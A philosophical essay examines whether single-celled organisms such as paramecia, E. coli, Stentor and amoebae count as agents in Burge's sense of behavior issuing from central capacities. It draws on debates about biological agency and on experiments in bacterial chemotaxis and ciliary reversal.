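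Buehler attributes the difference between active and passive attention to a higher-level system that psychologists call the executive system. It switches a person between tasks, keeps relevant information in working memory, assigns limited mental resources and suppresses distractions. It regulates a guided search but not an involuntary shift of attention toward a bang.

This could be a mere correlation, so Buehler applies a test from the philosophy of science. If the executive system is part of the capacity to guide attention, then interfering with the system should disturb the guiding, and starting to guide attention should activate the system. Experiments have found both effects. People need 200 to 500 milliseconds to prepare to search for something they have seen a picture of, and with less time they search more slowly and make more errors. Counting backward during a search also slows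 them down. When people search for a shape they have just seen, electrical recordings from the brain show the signal that accompanies holding an object in working memory.

Damage to the primary visual cortex would also disrupt many searches. Buehler does not count this region as part of the capacity because the effect is too unspecific, since the damage would equally affect what a person sees when she isn't guiding anything.

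The same reasoning weakens Pollon's argument. A cell's nucleus is unspecific in this way, and so is the central nervous system as a whole. Without either one, swimming would eventually stop, but so would almost everything else. This is a good reason to deny that either is the center Burge has in mind, but it leaves open whether something more specific is. Buehler's proposal isn't trivial either, because it would have been wrong if executive regulation had turned up equally in guided and involuntary shifts of attention.

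His argument, however, covers only visual attention in human beings. He believes that executive control is behind all human action but does not try to prove it, and he says that other organisms may act and guide their activities without an executive system. The human executive system also works largely on representations, such as the birder's image of the robin, so it cannot be the sort of center a paramecium has.

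Buehler's method might apply to a paramecium even if the executive system does not. An experimenter could look for a process that is active when the cell swims and turns but not when it drifts, then check whether disturbing that process disrupts the swimming without affecting digestion or protein transfer. The search might well fail, and Pollon wants empirical claims to be able to fail. But Buehler knew what to look for because the birder's behavior is so flexible, and Burge allows that the simplest agents may only react. Buehler avoids contradicting Burge by saying that none of his marks of guidance is strictly necessary, but this leaves an experimenter with little to look for when an organism's responses are rigid.

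### Control without a brain

Joshua Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021) discusses control along with action, skill and knowledge. Buehler lists a 2014 work by Shepherd among attempts to specify how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to be an action. Such accounts can be very useful for people, but they don't help with a paramecium, because it has no intentions.

In *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, a short piece on his own book, Wayne Wu writes that an agent can take in different inputs and respond in different ways, so it needs biases to settle which input will guide which response. He calls this the Selection Problem. He argues that solving it means selecting some inputs over others, and that this selection is attention, so attention guides every action. A paramecium can respond to touch and heat, and it can swim forward, back up or turn, so it seems to face a small Selection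 Problem too. Few people would say that it attends to anything, but that may only reflect how they use the word "attention".

Selection is too common to distinguish central coordination from other control. An immune system responds to many invaders in many ways. The bang behind the birder draws her attention away from everything else she could see or hear, yet Buehler counts this shift of attention as passive. Wu would presumably reply that he is talking about the inputs and responses of an agent. But then we already have to know which selections belong to the agent and which belong to its parts, and a definition of "central" was supposed to tell us that.

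"Central" can also be defined by hierarchy instead of anatomy. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, connect agency with hierarchical structure and control inside a system, and with the system's goal-directedness. A process could then count as central if it is high enough in such a hierarchy, which a single cell might have. But hormones form hierarchies too. The hypothalamus controls the pituitary gland, which controls the thyroid, yet releasing thyroid hormone is not an action anyone performs. To repair Burge's account with hierarchy, one would have to specify how high is high enough, or what sort of goal the hierarchy must serve.

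Pollon's own theory offers the most promising role for a single cell, even though he means it to replace Burge's account. He calls the simplest kind of agency "Utopic Behavior", in which an organism moves through its surroundings toward the best overall place to be, given needs that often compete. His examples are *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that swims in response to light, and *Daphnia*, a tiny crustacean that moves up and down in the water each day. He argues that each uses several kinds of sensory input, rather than simply responding to one feature of its surroundings, and ends up in a position that trades some needs off against others.

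If an alga's movement depends on a trade-off between influences, something in the cell has to combine them into one result, even if no single part does it. Burge could use "central" to mean that a process has this combining role. Biologists could test for it by changing one condition, such as the supply of a nutrient, and seeing whether the cell then responds differently to light.

Requiring trade-offs isn't enough to exclude shivering, because the body also has to balance warmth against the energy it spends on shivering, and it does so without the person's help. Pollon excludes shivering by requiring that the organism move from one place to another. Burge could add the same requirement, but he would have to give up some of his own examples, such as an animal eating without leaving the spot. The change of place, rather than central control, would then distinguish swimming from shivering.

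## Whether a whole organism can be the source of its behavior

Suppose a biologist found that a paramecium has the center Burge needs, something that controls its swimming but not its digestion. That center would still be a part of the cell, or several parts working together. Each beat of the cilia also has causes in the cell's parts, such as charged particles crossing the membrane and proteins changing shape. Once we have listed these causes, it isn't obvious what we add by saying that the paramecium swam.

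When we say that a whole organism is the source of its behavior, we might mean that the organism is a cause in addition to its parts. We might instead mean only that its parts worked together in a certain way, or we might just be using a convenient way of talking. Burge can't accept the last reading, because he thinks that swimming and drifting really differ.

### The disappearing agent

The same puzzle arises for the belief-desire account of action. On the causal version of that account, a woman's desire for warmth and her belief about the heater cause her legs to move. But she is not identical with her desire or her belief. The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in 1966 that if she really causes something, no event or state distinct from her can be the real cause. The causal theory seems to make her just the place where her mental states cause her movements. Philosophers call this the problem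 of the disappearing agent.

A committed causal theorist may see no problem here, since on this theory acting just is having one's beliefs and desires cause one's movements in the right way. Asking how such a movement could be an action would be like asking how a heart attack could be the heart suddenly stopping (strictly, this is cardiac arrest, but the analogy doesn't depend on the difference). McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, replies that people discovered what heart attacks are by looking for what explained familiar symptoms, such as chest pain and a numb left arm. Action has familiar features too. For example, agents control what they do and are responsible for some of the results. So it makes sense to ask whether movements with mental causes have these features.

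Michael Bratman and David Velleman try to bring the agent back into explanations of action by giving a larger role to deliberation and reflection. McAdam thinks that the problem already arises for behavior that involves no reflection. Bears and giraffes begin and control their own movements without reflecting on their reasons, and so do people when they reach for food. He calls this simpler power "basic self-movement". If the agent is missing from the explanation of these movements, adding a plan won't restore her.

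McAdam's solution relies on norms. When a quarterback throws a pass and a receiver carries it into the end zone, the team scores a touchdown. The team doesn't do anything in addition to what its players do. The players' movements count as the team's because the rules of football and the players' positions give them that role. He calls this structure "constitutive teleology", in which the whole has characteristic ends and the functions of its parts depend on those ends. A movement belongs to the whole when the part that causes it has the function of producing behavior in pursuit of the whole's ends.

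He applies this to teams, robots and animals, and he derives an animal's ends from the life cycle of its species. In human beings, the relevant part is the faculty of desire, whose function is to track what is good for the person and move her to pursue it.

This is a good answer to Taylor, since a team can score without being identical to its receiver. But it doesn't draw Burge's distinction. One function of the hypothalamus is to make a cold mammal shiver, which helps keep the mammal alive, so shivering seems to count as self-movement under McAdam's general formula. He can exclude shivering by requiring that a desire cause the movement, but that also excludes the paramecium's swimming. He also needs a theory of which norms apply to living things, because they, unlike games, have no written rules.

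### Potter and Mitchell's eight conditions

McAdam allows that a part causes the movement and explains why the movement still counts as the whole organism's. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, make the bolder claim that the whole organism is itself a cause, even though it consists entirely of physical parts. They want to rule out attributing its behavior instead to the environment, to some part inside it, or to its smallest physical components. They propose eight conditions, each of which a system can meet to varying degrees.

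**Thermodynamic autonomy.** An agent needs a boundary and must do work to avoid settling into equilibrium with its surroundings. A cell's membrane shelters it from many outside influences. Receptors in the membrane can signal that a chemical is present without letting it in, so the cell's response depends partly on its own state.

An agent must last long enough to have effects. An organism lasts by constantly rebuilding itself, replacing its atoms while keeping its organization, whereas a rock lasts because it is hard and inert.

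An agent must start some of its activity itself. Nerve circuits called central pattern generators spontaneously produce the rhythms that animals use in walking, swimming and flying. Brain-imaging research has found that the activity specific to a task is typically only 1 to 2 percent of the background activity in the relevant areas. These findings are good evidence that a stimulus usually modifies ongoing activity, but weaker evidence that the whole organism is the source of its behavior, because a pattern generator is a subsystem.

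Holistic integration is the condition most relevant to Burge. When a bacterium swims toward food, a well-understood chemical pathway links the receptor that detects the food to the flagellum that moves the cell. Potter and Mitchell argue against treating the pathway, rather than the bacterium, as the cause of the swimming, because the cell's metabolic state constantly affects the pathway, so the same stimulus can lead to different movements. Bacteria also combine information about acidity and temperature, and they respond to changes in concentration over time. The pathway looks self-contained only because experimenters hold the rest of the cell steady. Potter and Mitchell conclude that when the activity of each part depends on all the others, nobody can single out one part as the cause.

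The evidence shows that the pathway is not the only cause, but it doesn't show that the contributions of different parts are inseparable. A car's speed depends on the slope, the load and the tires as well as the accelerator, yet a mechanic can work out what each contributes. Integration also doesn't distinguish action from other processes, since digestion depends on it too. Potter and Mitchell describe what sort of system can be an agent, whereas Burge also has to say which of an agent's processes are actions.

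**Low-level indeterminacy.** Quantum physics gives only probabilities for what a system will do next, so on their view even a complete description of its smallest components does not fix its future. They think this leaves room for larger-scale organization to influence what the system does. They treat randomness as necessary for agency, though not sufficient. This commitment is risky because some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic.

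Potter and Mitchell appeal to multiple realizability, the fact that different small-scale arrangements can make up the same larger pattern. Many neurons fire when they receive enough signals within a short time, regardless of exactly when each signal arrives, so Potter and Mitchell take the larger pattern to be the cause. This argument is more convincing, and it doesn't need indeterminism. A vending machine, for example, responds to the total value of the coins and not to which coins they are. But this example also suggests that large-scale causes are common and have no special connection with agency.

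**Historicity.** A full explanation of a response includes both what triggered it and why the organism is set up to respond that way. A bacterium approaches a food chemical because approaching it helped the bacterium's ancestors survive. Potter and Mitchell say that the chemical has therefore come to mean something good to the bacterium. Burge would accept this history and say that it gives the response a function, but he would not say that the cell represents anything.

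Food is good for the whole bacterium, not for its receptor, because the bacterium is what survives and reproduces. Likewise, in complex animals, beliefs and desires belong to the animal, not to its neurons. Potter and Mitchell therefore think it incoherent to replace the agent with its mental states. They write that when all those states work together, shaped by the organism's history, this "just is agent causation".

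This conclusion is less radical than it sounds, because a causal theorist can agree that only people have desires and still say that those desires cause actions. If agent causation is just an organism's states working together, the whole organism is not an additional cause.

### Behavior that selection has already settled

According to Potter and Mitchell, an organism's history gives it causal power. The philosopher Hugh Desmond sees that history as a reason to doubt this power. In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, he discusses the common view that agency is the capacity for goal-directed behavior. He objects that if natural selection has shaped such behavior, then selection is its true cause, not the organism, just as a robot lawnmower's designer is the true cause of what the lawnmower does.

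He sets this out with a formula, B = *f*(Γ), where Γ is everything the organism senses, B is what it does, and *f* is the rule that connects them. If selection explains why the organism has that rule, then selection has in effect determined in advance what the organism will do. Feedback makes no difference, because a programmer can easily write a rule that makes a machine keep reducing its distance from a goal.

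Desmond holds that agency begins where natural selection has not determined what an organism does. An organism with several goals may face a situation unlike any its ancestors faced, where its inherited goals do not settle what to do. It then has to weigh them and take one course. Desmond calls this deliberation and applies the model even to bacteria. The physical counterpart is symmetry breaking, as when a pencil balanced on its point falls to one side.

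The lawnmower example confuses how a thing came to be built with what makes it move now. The engineers who designed the mower are not the ones cutting the grass. Similarly, natural selection can explain why paramecia tend to turn away from obstacles, but not why a particular paramecium turned at a particular moment.

Desmond also argues that no program could cover every case, citing a proof that certain decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable. But the proof shows only that no general procedure can always determine whether a good enough policy exists. An organism facing such a problem could still be following a simple rule that works tolerably well.

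But Desmond does disagree with Burge, who allows the simplest action to be a mere reaction. If Desmond is right, a paramecium whose ancestry had fixed all its responses would not be acting.

### Whether agency is a useful fiction

Treating agency as a way of describing organisms would avoid the question of causes. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman define an agent as a system that has a purpose, does as much as it can to achieve it when its environment changes, and is itself a cause of that purpose being achieved. The last condition excludes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. They also ask whether science could replace explanations that mention agency without losing anything, and whether agency is real in the way that a bird's wings are.

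| Position | Could science do without agency? | Is agency real in the way wings are? |
|---|---|---|
| Neo-Fisherian | Yes | No |
| Neo-Aristotelian | No | Yes |
| Kantian | No | No |
| Dispensable but real | Yes | Yes |

On the Neo-Fisherian view, named after the biologist Ronald Fisher, "the stag fights to gain access to mates" is shorthand for an explanation by natural selection. Neo-Aristotelians hold that the stag's purpose is itself part of nature. Desmond and Huneman defend the Kantian view that rational beings cannot avoid seeing organisms as agents. They attribute this to the nature of reason rather than to limited computing power or a quirk of human evolution.

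The Kantian view would be a problem for Burge. He holds that action existed before perception or reason, so he needs the difference between action and other behavior to exist whether or not anyone has to see it.

He could more easily hold that agency is dispensable but real. Desmond and Huneman dismiss this combination because, by Ockham's razor, we shouldn't believe in things our explanations don't need. But the razor applies to extra entities, and "action" may name a way in which things we already believe in are organized. An ocean wave would still exist even if a physicist described it molecule by molecule and never used the word "wave".

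### The case against biological agency

Some critics think biologists should stop calling most organisms agents. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*), DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticize a recent movement that attributes agency to every living thing. Its members describe agency as a capacity for goal-directed, self-determined activity, and say neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it.

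DiFrisco and Gawne accept that organisms tend toward some outcomes and away from others. But biologists have to explain this tendency, and calling the organism an agent doesn't explain it. Natural selection explains it, because organisms with traits that helped them survive and reproduce left more descendants with the same traits. Selection even explains some behavior that goes wrong. Some insects lay their eggs on car hoods, apparently mistaking them for water, because responding to the same cues led their ancestors to real water.

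They argue that there is no good way to tell what an organism's goals are without appealing to selection. Some philosophers define a goal as a state that a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance, but this definition would wrongly include dying and being kept near the ground by gravity. Asking what benefits the individual doesn't help either. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they suffer internal bleeding and die soon after the breeding season. This looks self-destructive, and the only way to find out whether it is adaptive is to compare how many offspring different males leave. People have goals unrelated to reproduction, such as winning a game, but they can tell an investigator about them.

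DiFrisco and Gawne also object that experimenters can't test agency. Biologists can study how a wound heals by interfering with a signaling molecule and seeing whether the wound still closes, but they can't remove the organism's agency while leaving everything else in place. They also can't use the claim that the organism has the goal of healing to predict when healing will fail.

Defenders of agency often reply that mechanisms are not enough, because what a part does depends on the whole. DiFrisco and Gawne think this only calls for a mechanism that includes more of the system. A stem cell's fate depends on signals from the tissue around it, so biologists study those signals too. Larger-scale features can even control smaller ones. For instance, the voltage across a neuron's membrane opens and closes its protein channels, but calling the voltage an agent adds nothing to the explanation.

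They are equally doubtful that a whole organism can be a cause. An experimenter tests whether one thing causes another by changing the first and looking for a change in the second. This works for a protein or for a cell's temperature. But changing the whole cell would mean doing something like crushing, moving or destroying it, which would also affect its parts, so no experiment could show that the whole was responsible and the parts were not. When researchers look more closely, they often find that a particular part is in control. In mammals, for example, a small group of neurons called the suprachiasmatic nucleus largely controls the body's daily rhythm.

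DiFrisco and Gawne also object to describing bacterial behavior as choice. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, switches to digesting lactose when lactose is available and glucose is scarce. Certain heated fluids and chemical mixtures also switch between stable patterns, and nobody thinks that they decide anything. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that biological agency is really a psychological idea, useful only for human beings and perhaps for other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates. They reject the suggestion that bacteria have a lesser degree of human agency, comparing it to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds flew to a lesser degree.

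### Replies to the critique

In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball thinks that DiFrisco and Gawne have mistaken a phenomenon for a theory. He compares agency to photosynthesis. Photosynthesis consists of events such as light absorption and electron transfer, but nobody concludes that it doesn't exist. In Ball's view, mechanisms produce agency in the same way, and organisms evolved those mechanisms.

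Ball adds that selection leaves a great deal unexplained. It explains why foxes chase hares, but whether a particular fox gives chase depends on how hungry it is, whether it has young to look after and how dangerous the pursuit would be. He hopes for a theory that would describe in general terms how organisms prioritize their goals.

This is a good reply to the claim that agency is a failed explanation, but it answers the demand for useful research less well. Ball can point to the study of animal decision-making, but that supports his case more for foxes than for simple organisms. He also says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues them through feedback between sensing and movement. But phages can't propel themselves, and they reach bacteria by drifting into them. His description would fit a white blood cell much better. This doesn't refute his argument, but it is just the sort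 of mistake that DiFrisco and Gawne warn about.

Other recent work makes more limited claims. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) says that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they risk leaving things out. A Neo-Fisherian could accept this as a reason to talk about goals without believing that organisms are really agents. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) still defends agent causation, but finds little empirical support for the claim that organisms literally control their own development.

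DiFrisco has kept to his position. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept and that extending it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing.

### Which arguments affect Burge

Much of this dispute does not affect Burge's view. He uses agency to classify behavior, not as an alternative to explanations by mechanism or selection. He can leave physiologists to explain how cilia beat, and he agrees that biological functions come from selection. Potter's doubts about development don't affect his view either, because he doesn't count growth as behavior.

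In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes two requirements for a naturalistic account of agency, which he calls causal location and explanatory indispensability. Burge's category of primitive agency goes some way toward meeting the second, because he needs it to explain what perception is for, though it may be of little use to someone studying cilia.

Causal location is a harder problem for Burge, because saying that behavior "issues from" central capacities is a claim about its causes. DiFrisco and Gawne are right that an experiment can't separate a whole organism from all of its parts. But Burge only needs a difference between one subsystem producing a movement by itself and several producing it under common control. Experimenters can look for this difference by disturbing the subsystems separately and in combination. On this reading, the whole organism is the source of its swimming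 much as McAdam's team is the source of a touchdown, and is not an extra cause in addition to its parts.

Burge must then say which kinds of common control count, which is again the problem of what "central" means. The suprachiasmatic nucleus, for example, coordinates sleep, body temperature and hormones throughout a mammal's body, but keeping a daily rhythm isn't an action.

The claim that agency is a psychological concept contradicts Burge, who would call it another case of hyper-intellectualization. DiFrisco and Gawne support their view partly with research on how readily people see purposes in nature. In one experiment, people had about three seconds to judge statements such as "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light". They tended to accept such statements under time pressure, even if they rejected them when they had more time. As DiFrisco and Gawne acknowledge,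 this doesn't show that organisms are not agents. But it adds to the doubts about starting, as Burge does, from behavior that strikes us as active. Evidence that an amoeba acts when it eats should come from how amoebae eat.

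## Paramecia, amoebae and bacteria

According to Pollon, Burge's single-celled agents are paramecia and amoebae, both eukaryotes. Burge denies that bacteria are agents, according to the only reports available, which are secondary and provide too little evidence to guess at his reasons.

But bacteria swim too, and some are good at finding food. If a paramecium acts when it swims and a bacterium doesn't, the two cells should differ in some way that matters to action, and the place to look is in how each one moves.

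### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli* is a rod about two micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) long. It swims with flagella, which in bacteria are stiff corkscrews, each rotated by a motor at its base. A cell typically has four to eight of them, according to *Decoding Bacterial Motility*, a 2025 review. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella wind together into a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight path, called a run. When a motor switches to clockwise, its flagellum changes from a left-handed coil to a right-handed one and leaves the bundle. The cell then tumbles and ends up pointing in a new direction. Runs last about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

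The cell's surroundings affect how soon it tumbles. Receptor proteins in its membrane bind certain chemicals, such as the amino acid aspartate. An enzyme attached to the receptors adds phosphate to a small protein called CheY. The phosphorylated form, CheY-P, diffuses through the cell and makes clockwise rotation more likely when it binds to a motor. When food binds to the receptors, the enzyme slows. Other molecules constantly remove the phosphate, so the level of CheY-P falls within a fraction of a second, the motors keep turning counterclockwise, and the run continues.

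With only this machinery, the cell would make no overall progress toward food. It would make longer runs where food was plentiful, but in every direction, so it would leave those places as readily as it entered them. It needs to respond to whether food is becoming more plentiful, which requires some record of how plentiful it was before.

This record is stored on the receptors. Enzymes add small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors or remove them, and these changes offset the effect of the food, so in a constant concentration the cell soon goes back to tumbling at its usual rate. Tagging takes several seconds, so the tags reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, while the food bound to the receptors reflects the present concentration. The enzyme that controls the motors is affected by both, so the motors in effect respond to the difference between the two concentrations.

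In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria make this comparison over time rather than between the two ends of the cell. They quickly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with more of an attractive chemical. The new concentration was the same everywhere, so no direction was better than any other. The bacteria nevertheless stopped tumbling and swam smoothly for a while, as they would if swimming toward food, and then returned to normal.

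### Climbing without steering

Biologists call *E. coli*'s movement toward food chemotaxis, but the name is misleading if one distinguishes taxis from kinesis. In a taxis, the stimulus directs the movement, as when an animal turns toward a light, while in a kinesis it only changes how fast the organism moves or how often it turns. *E. coli* tumbles less often when conditions are improving, and each tumble points it in a more or less random direction, so by this distinction its behavior is a kinesis.

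A simple example shows that this is enough. Suppose a bacterium can swim only up or down a line along which the concentration of food rises steadily. It swims at speed *v*, and each tumble is equally likely to send it either way. Let its runs last *t*₁ on average when it is going up and *t*₂ when it is going down. An average run up covers *vt*₁ and an average run down covers *vt*₂, so one of each moves the cell up by *v*(*t*₁ − *t*₂) and takes *t*₁ + *t*₂. Its average speed up the gradient is therefore

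drift = *v*(*t*₁ − *t*₂)/(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

For illustration, if a cell swims at 20 micrometers a second and its runs last 1.2 seconds up the gradient and 0.9 seconds down it, the cell gains 24 micrometers and loses 18 every 2.1 seconds. It therefore drifts up the gradient at about 2.9 micrometers a second, one seventh of its swimming speed. In a minute it climbs about 170 micrometers, more than eighty times its own length.

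The formula leaves out the time spent tumbling. If each tumble lasts a tenth of a second, the drift falls to about 2.6 micrometers a second. Real bacteria can also swim at any angle to the gradient. If the average run time rises from 0.9 to 1.2 seconds in proportion to how directly the cell is heading uphill, the drift is a third of the one-dimensional value, which is still a steady climb. Very long runs would not help much, because collisions with water molecules keep turning the cell, and after about ten seconds it has lost its original heading.

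*E. coli* does not steer toward food, and the direction of its movement appears only in the average over many runs. This does not by itself rule out calling its behavior action. Suppose a blindfolded child is looking for a hidden toy while her friends call out "warmer" or "colder". If she walked straight on at "warmer" and turned at random at "colder", she would find the toy in much the same way as *E. coli* finds food. She would be searching for it, even though nothing told her which way to turn. Unlike the bacterium, she intends to find the toy, but neither of them steers.

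### The paramecium's avoiding reaction

A paramecium is about a hundred times as long as *E. coli*. Around 1900 the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings studied how it backs away from obstacles and turns, which he called the avoiding reaction. This reaction depends on the voltage across the cell's membrane, which is why Brette calls the paramecium a "swimming neuron".

At rest, the inside of the cell is electrically negative compared with the water outside. A touch at the front opens channels in the membrane that let in positive charge, which makes the inside less negative. This voltage change spreads almost at once over the entire membrane, including the part that covers the cilia. There it opens other channels, which let calcium into the cilia. The calcium reverses the direction of each cilium's power stroke. Because thousands of cilia reverse at about the same time, the cell swims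 backward.

The reversal ends by itself. The incoming calcium helps close the channels it came through, potassium flowing out restores the voltage, and the cell removes the extra calcium from the cilia. The cilia recover at different times, and the cell swings around while some are beating forward and others are not. Once they all beat normally again, it swims forward in a new direction. A harder knock usually produces a larger change in voltage and a longer retreat. A touch at the rear instead makes the inside of the cell more negative and the forward beat faster, so the cell darts away.

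In 1972, Yutaka Naitoh and Hiroshi Kaneko treated paramecia with a detergent that destroyed the membrane's ability to keep calcium out. The cells were dead, but when Naitoh and Kaneko supplied the chemical fuel that cilia use, the cilia beat and the dead cells swam forward. In a solution with slightly more calcium, they swam backward. The cilia can therefore reverse without a living membrane if there is enough calcium around them. In a live cell, the membrane lets calcium into all the cilia together when something touches the front of the cell.

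The dead paramecia also show that a body can move as a unit without acting. Their whole bodies moved as they swam, but nothing in them linked the swimming to what they ran into. Burge requires that behavior come from central capacities, so for him it is more useful to look at what they lacked than at the unity of their movement.

A paramecium's turn is no better aimed than a bacterium's tumble. Jennings found that a paramecium turns toward the side away from its mouth, whichever side the obstacle is on. Since the cell rolls as it swims, that side may face in any direction, and the turn can easily send the cell into the same obstacle again. It then backs up and tries again.

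Repeated turns of this kind can bring paramecia together in a good place. Jennings put a drop of weak acid into water containing paramecia. Some swam into it by chance, not by steering toward it, and didn't react as they entered. When they reached the edge on their way out, they gave the avoiding reaction and stayed inside, and the drop soon filled with them. This too is kinesis, so if the lack of steering means that bacteria don't act, it means the same for these paramecia.

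### Whether flagella act together

A paramecium's cilia reverse together because they share one voltage. For *E. coli*, the question is whether the flagella also work together, or whether each motor switches independently and the cell's movement is only their combined effect.

Mears, Koirala and colleagues (2014), in *Escherichia coli swimming is robust against variations in flagellar number*, tested this at the University of Illinois and Baylor College of Medicine. Some earlier models had treated a tumble as a kind of majority vote among the flagella. But other researchers had seen a single clockwise flagellum break up a run, which suggested that each one has a veto. If the motors also switch independently, a cell runs only while all of them happen to be turning counterclockwise. Suppose that each of *N* motors spends a fraction *c* of its time turning clockwise. The cell should then spend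 a fraction

1 − (1 − *c*)^*N*

of its time tumbling. If *c* is 10 percent, for example, a cell with one flagellum should tumble 10 percent of the time, a cell with three 27 percent and a cell with six 47 percent.

To observe both the flagella and the cell's behavior, researchers held single bacteria at each end with focused laser beams. The trapped cell could still turn its flagella, and its body rolled steadily during a run and moved erratically during a tumble, which changed the light it scattered. The flagella were labeled with a fluorescent dye so that a high-speed camera could show the shape of each filament, and hence which way its motor was turning. Researchers could follow a cell for 8 to 40 seconds before the dye faded, long enough for about five runs and tumbles.

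Cells with several flagella tumbled less than the formula predicted, as if they had fewer flagella than they did. One clockwise flagellum could cause a tumble, but in 117 of the 210 tumbles examined in these cells (56 percent), more than one was turning clockwise, which is more than independent switching would produce. When one motor switched, others on the same cell tended to switch too, and the correlation lasted about a second.

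The motors might have influenced one another physically, for instance through their tangled filaments. Mears and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements with a mutant whose CheY is active with or without phosphate. The mutant's flagella are as close together as a normal cell's, but the signal from the receptors no longer reaches them. In these cells the correlation disappeared and the simple formula held. The best explanation is that the level of CheY-P in a normal cell rises and falls, and all the motors respond to the same changes.

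The correlation alone doesn't show that the flagella are coordinated. People in a town open their umbrellas at about the same time when it starts to rain, though nobody is coordinating them. The flagella also respond to a common cause, and random fluctuations in it produce the correlation. But CheY-P has the function of controlling the motors, whereas rain doesn't have the function of getting umbrellas opened. The flagella are therefore more like rowers following a slightly unsteady drumbeat, whose shared irregularities show that they are all following the same drum.

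*Cracking its whips* (Schwink 2014), the university's own account of the experiment, quotes Yann Chemla, one of the experiment's leaders, on why the correlation may be useful. The number of flagella varies a lot from cell to cell. If flagella switched independently, he says, cells with few of them would run too much and cells with many would tumble too much. Cells that run too much might swim out of a good place, and cells that tumble too much might never leave a bad one. This benefit is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that selection favored the correlation because of it.

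Insensitivity to the number of flagella can also come from mechanics rather than signaling. *Run-and-tumble dynamics of Escherichia coli is governed by its mechanical properties*, a 2025 simulation study, modeled bacteria with two to seven flagella. Swimming speed stayed almost the same up to about five flagella and then fell slightly. The study attributes this to mechanical factors, such as how much the body wobbles. So a speed that barely changes with the number of flagella is poor evidence of coordination. The mutant is much better evidence, because cutting off the shared signal removed the correlation without changing the flagella themselves.

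### A center in each cell

Buehler identified the executive system in people by looking for a process that is specific to guided activity and whose disruption disturbs the guidance. One can apply the same test to both these cells.

Geneticists have bred paramecia, called pawns after the chess piece, that cannot swim backward because the calcium channels in their cilia don't work properly. Pawns swim forward, feed and divide, but they don't give the avoiding reaction when they meet an obstacle. Similarly, *E. coli* that cannot make CheY swim in long, smooth runs, hardly ever tumble and cannot follow a gradient, yet they grow well enough in broth, where food is everywhere. In both cases the damage affects how the cell directs its swimming but leaves most of what keeps it alive intact.

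These results weaken Pollon's claim that control in single cells is too diffuse for anything to play a central role. Many parts of a paramecium contribute to its swimming, but the voltage across its membrane links what happens at the front to what cilia all over the body do next. CheY-P links a bacterium's receptors to its flagella in the same way. Neither the voltage nor CheY-P is an organ like a brain, but both count as centers if a center is whatever does this linking.

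Shivering would also pass this test, which is a problem for Burge. A signal from the hypothalamus goes to muscles throughout the body, and damage in the right place can stop the shivering without stopping digestion. The test therefore can't establish that either cell acts. It does show that if a shared signal of this kind makes a paramecium's avoiding reaction an action, the same reason applies to a bacterium.

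Paramecia and *E. coli* use different kinds of signal, but their difference in size is enough to explain that. CheY-P takes about two tenths of a second to diffuse from one end of *E. coli* to the other. Diffusion time increases with the square of the distance, so in a cell a hundred times as long, the same protein would take ten thousand times as long, or about half an hour. A paramecium that relied on it would hit an obstacle many times before its rear cilia reversed. A paramecium therefore needs a faster signal, but CheY-P still counts as a signal to the whole cell in *E. coli*.

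### What *Stentor* does when it is annoyed

Some single-celled eukaryotes can do more than back up and turn. *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped relative of the paramecium, attaches itself to a surface by its narrow end and sweeps food into its mouth with cilia. In the early 1900s Jennings squirted irritating particles at it and reported that it tried one response after another. In the 1960s other researchers failed to reproduce this, but they used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims away much more readily. Many biologists stopped believing Jennings's report after that failure.

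Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena repeated the experiment with the right species in 2019, in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*. They delivered pulses of tiny plastic beads close to the cell's mouth and filmed its response. The cell might bend away, reverse its cilia to push the beads off, contract toward its base, or let go and swim away. Individual cells varied a great deal, and many skipped a step. Across all the experiments, though, the responses tended to come in that order, with those that took less effort before the more drastic ones. Once a cell had begun to contract, its choice between contracting again and letting go was consistent with a fair coin toss.

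The stimulus was the same each time, so the cell's response must have depended partly on what had already happened to it. *Stentor* moved on to stronger responses, which rules out habituation, in which an organism responds less and less to something harmless. A single fixed reflex pathway could not produce such a sequence. Something in the cell has to keep track of the earlier irritation and suppress one response while another is under way. A paramecium's more uniform reaction doesn't provide this kind of evidence for central coordination.

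*Stentor* is therefore a better example for Burge than the paramecium, but it does little to support a boundary between eukaryotes and bacteria. Burge allows the simplest action to be a mere reaction, so he can't require a series of different responses from *E. coli*. If he did, he might also have to exclude the paramecium, since its avoiding reaction is closer to a bacterial tumble than to what *Stentor* does.

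### Amoebae

An amoeba has no cilia and moves by changing its shape. It pushes out part of its body as a pseudopod, or "false foot", and the rest flows after it. When it reaches something edible, it extends pseudopods around both sides until they meet and enclose the food. Jennings once watched an amoeba swallow a piece of another amoeba, lose it and go after it again. He thought that if amoebae were large enough to meet in daily life, people would readily credit them with feelings and desires. People do the same with Heider and Simmel's animated shapes, so this readiness is weak evidence that amoebae have feelings or desires.

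*Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba, has receptors all over its surface and can follow a chemical gradient even when the concentration differs by only a percent or two between its front and back. Filaments grow and push the membrane outward on the side where the signal is stronger, while the other sides contract. The amoeba steers, so its movement is a taxis, unlike the paramecium's gathering in acid.

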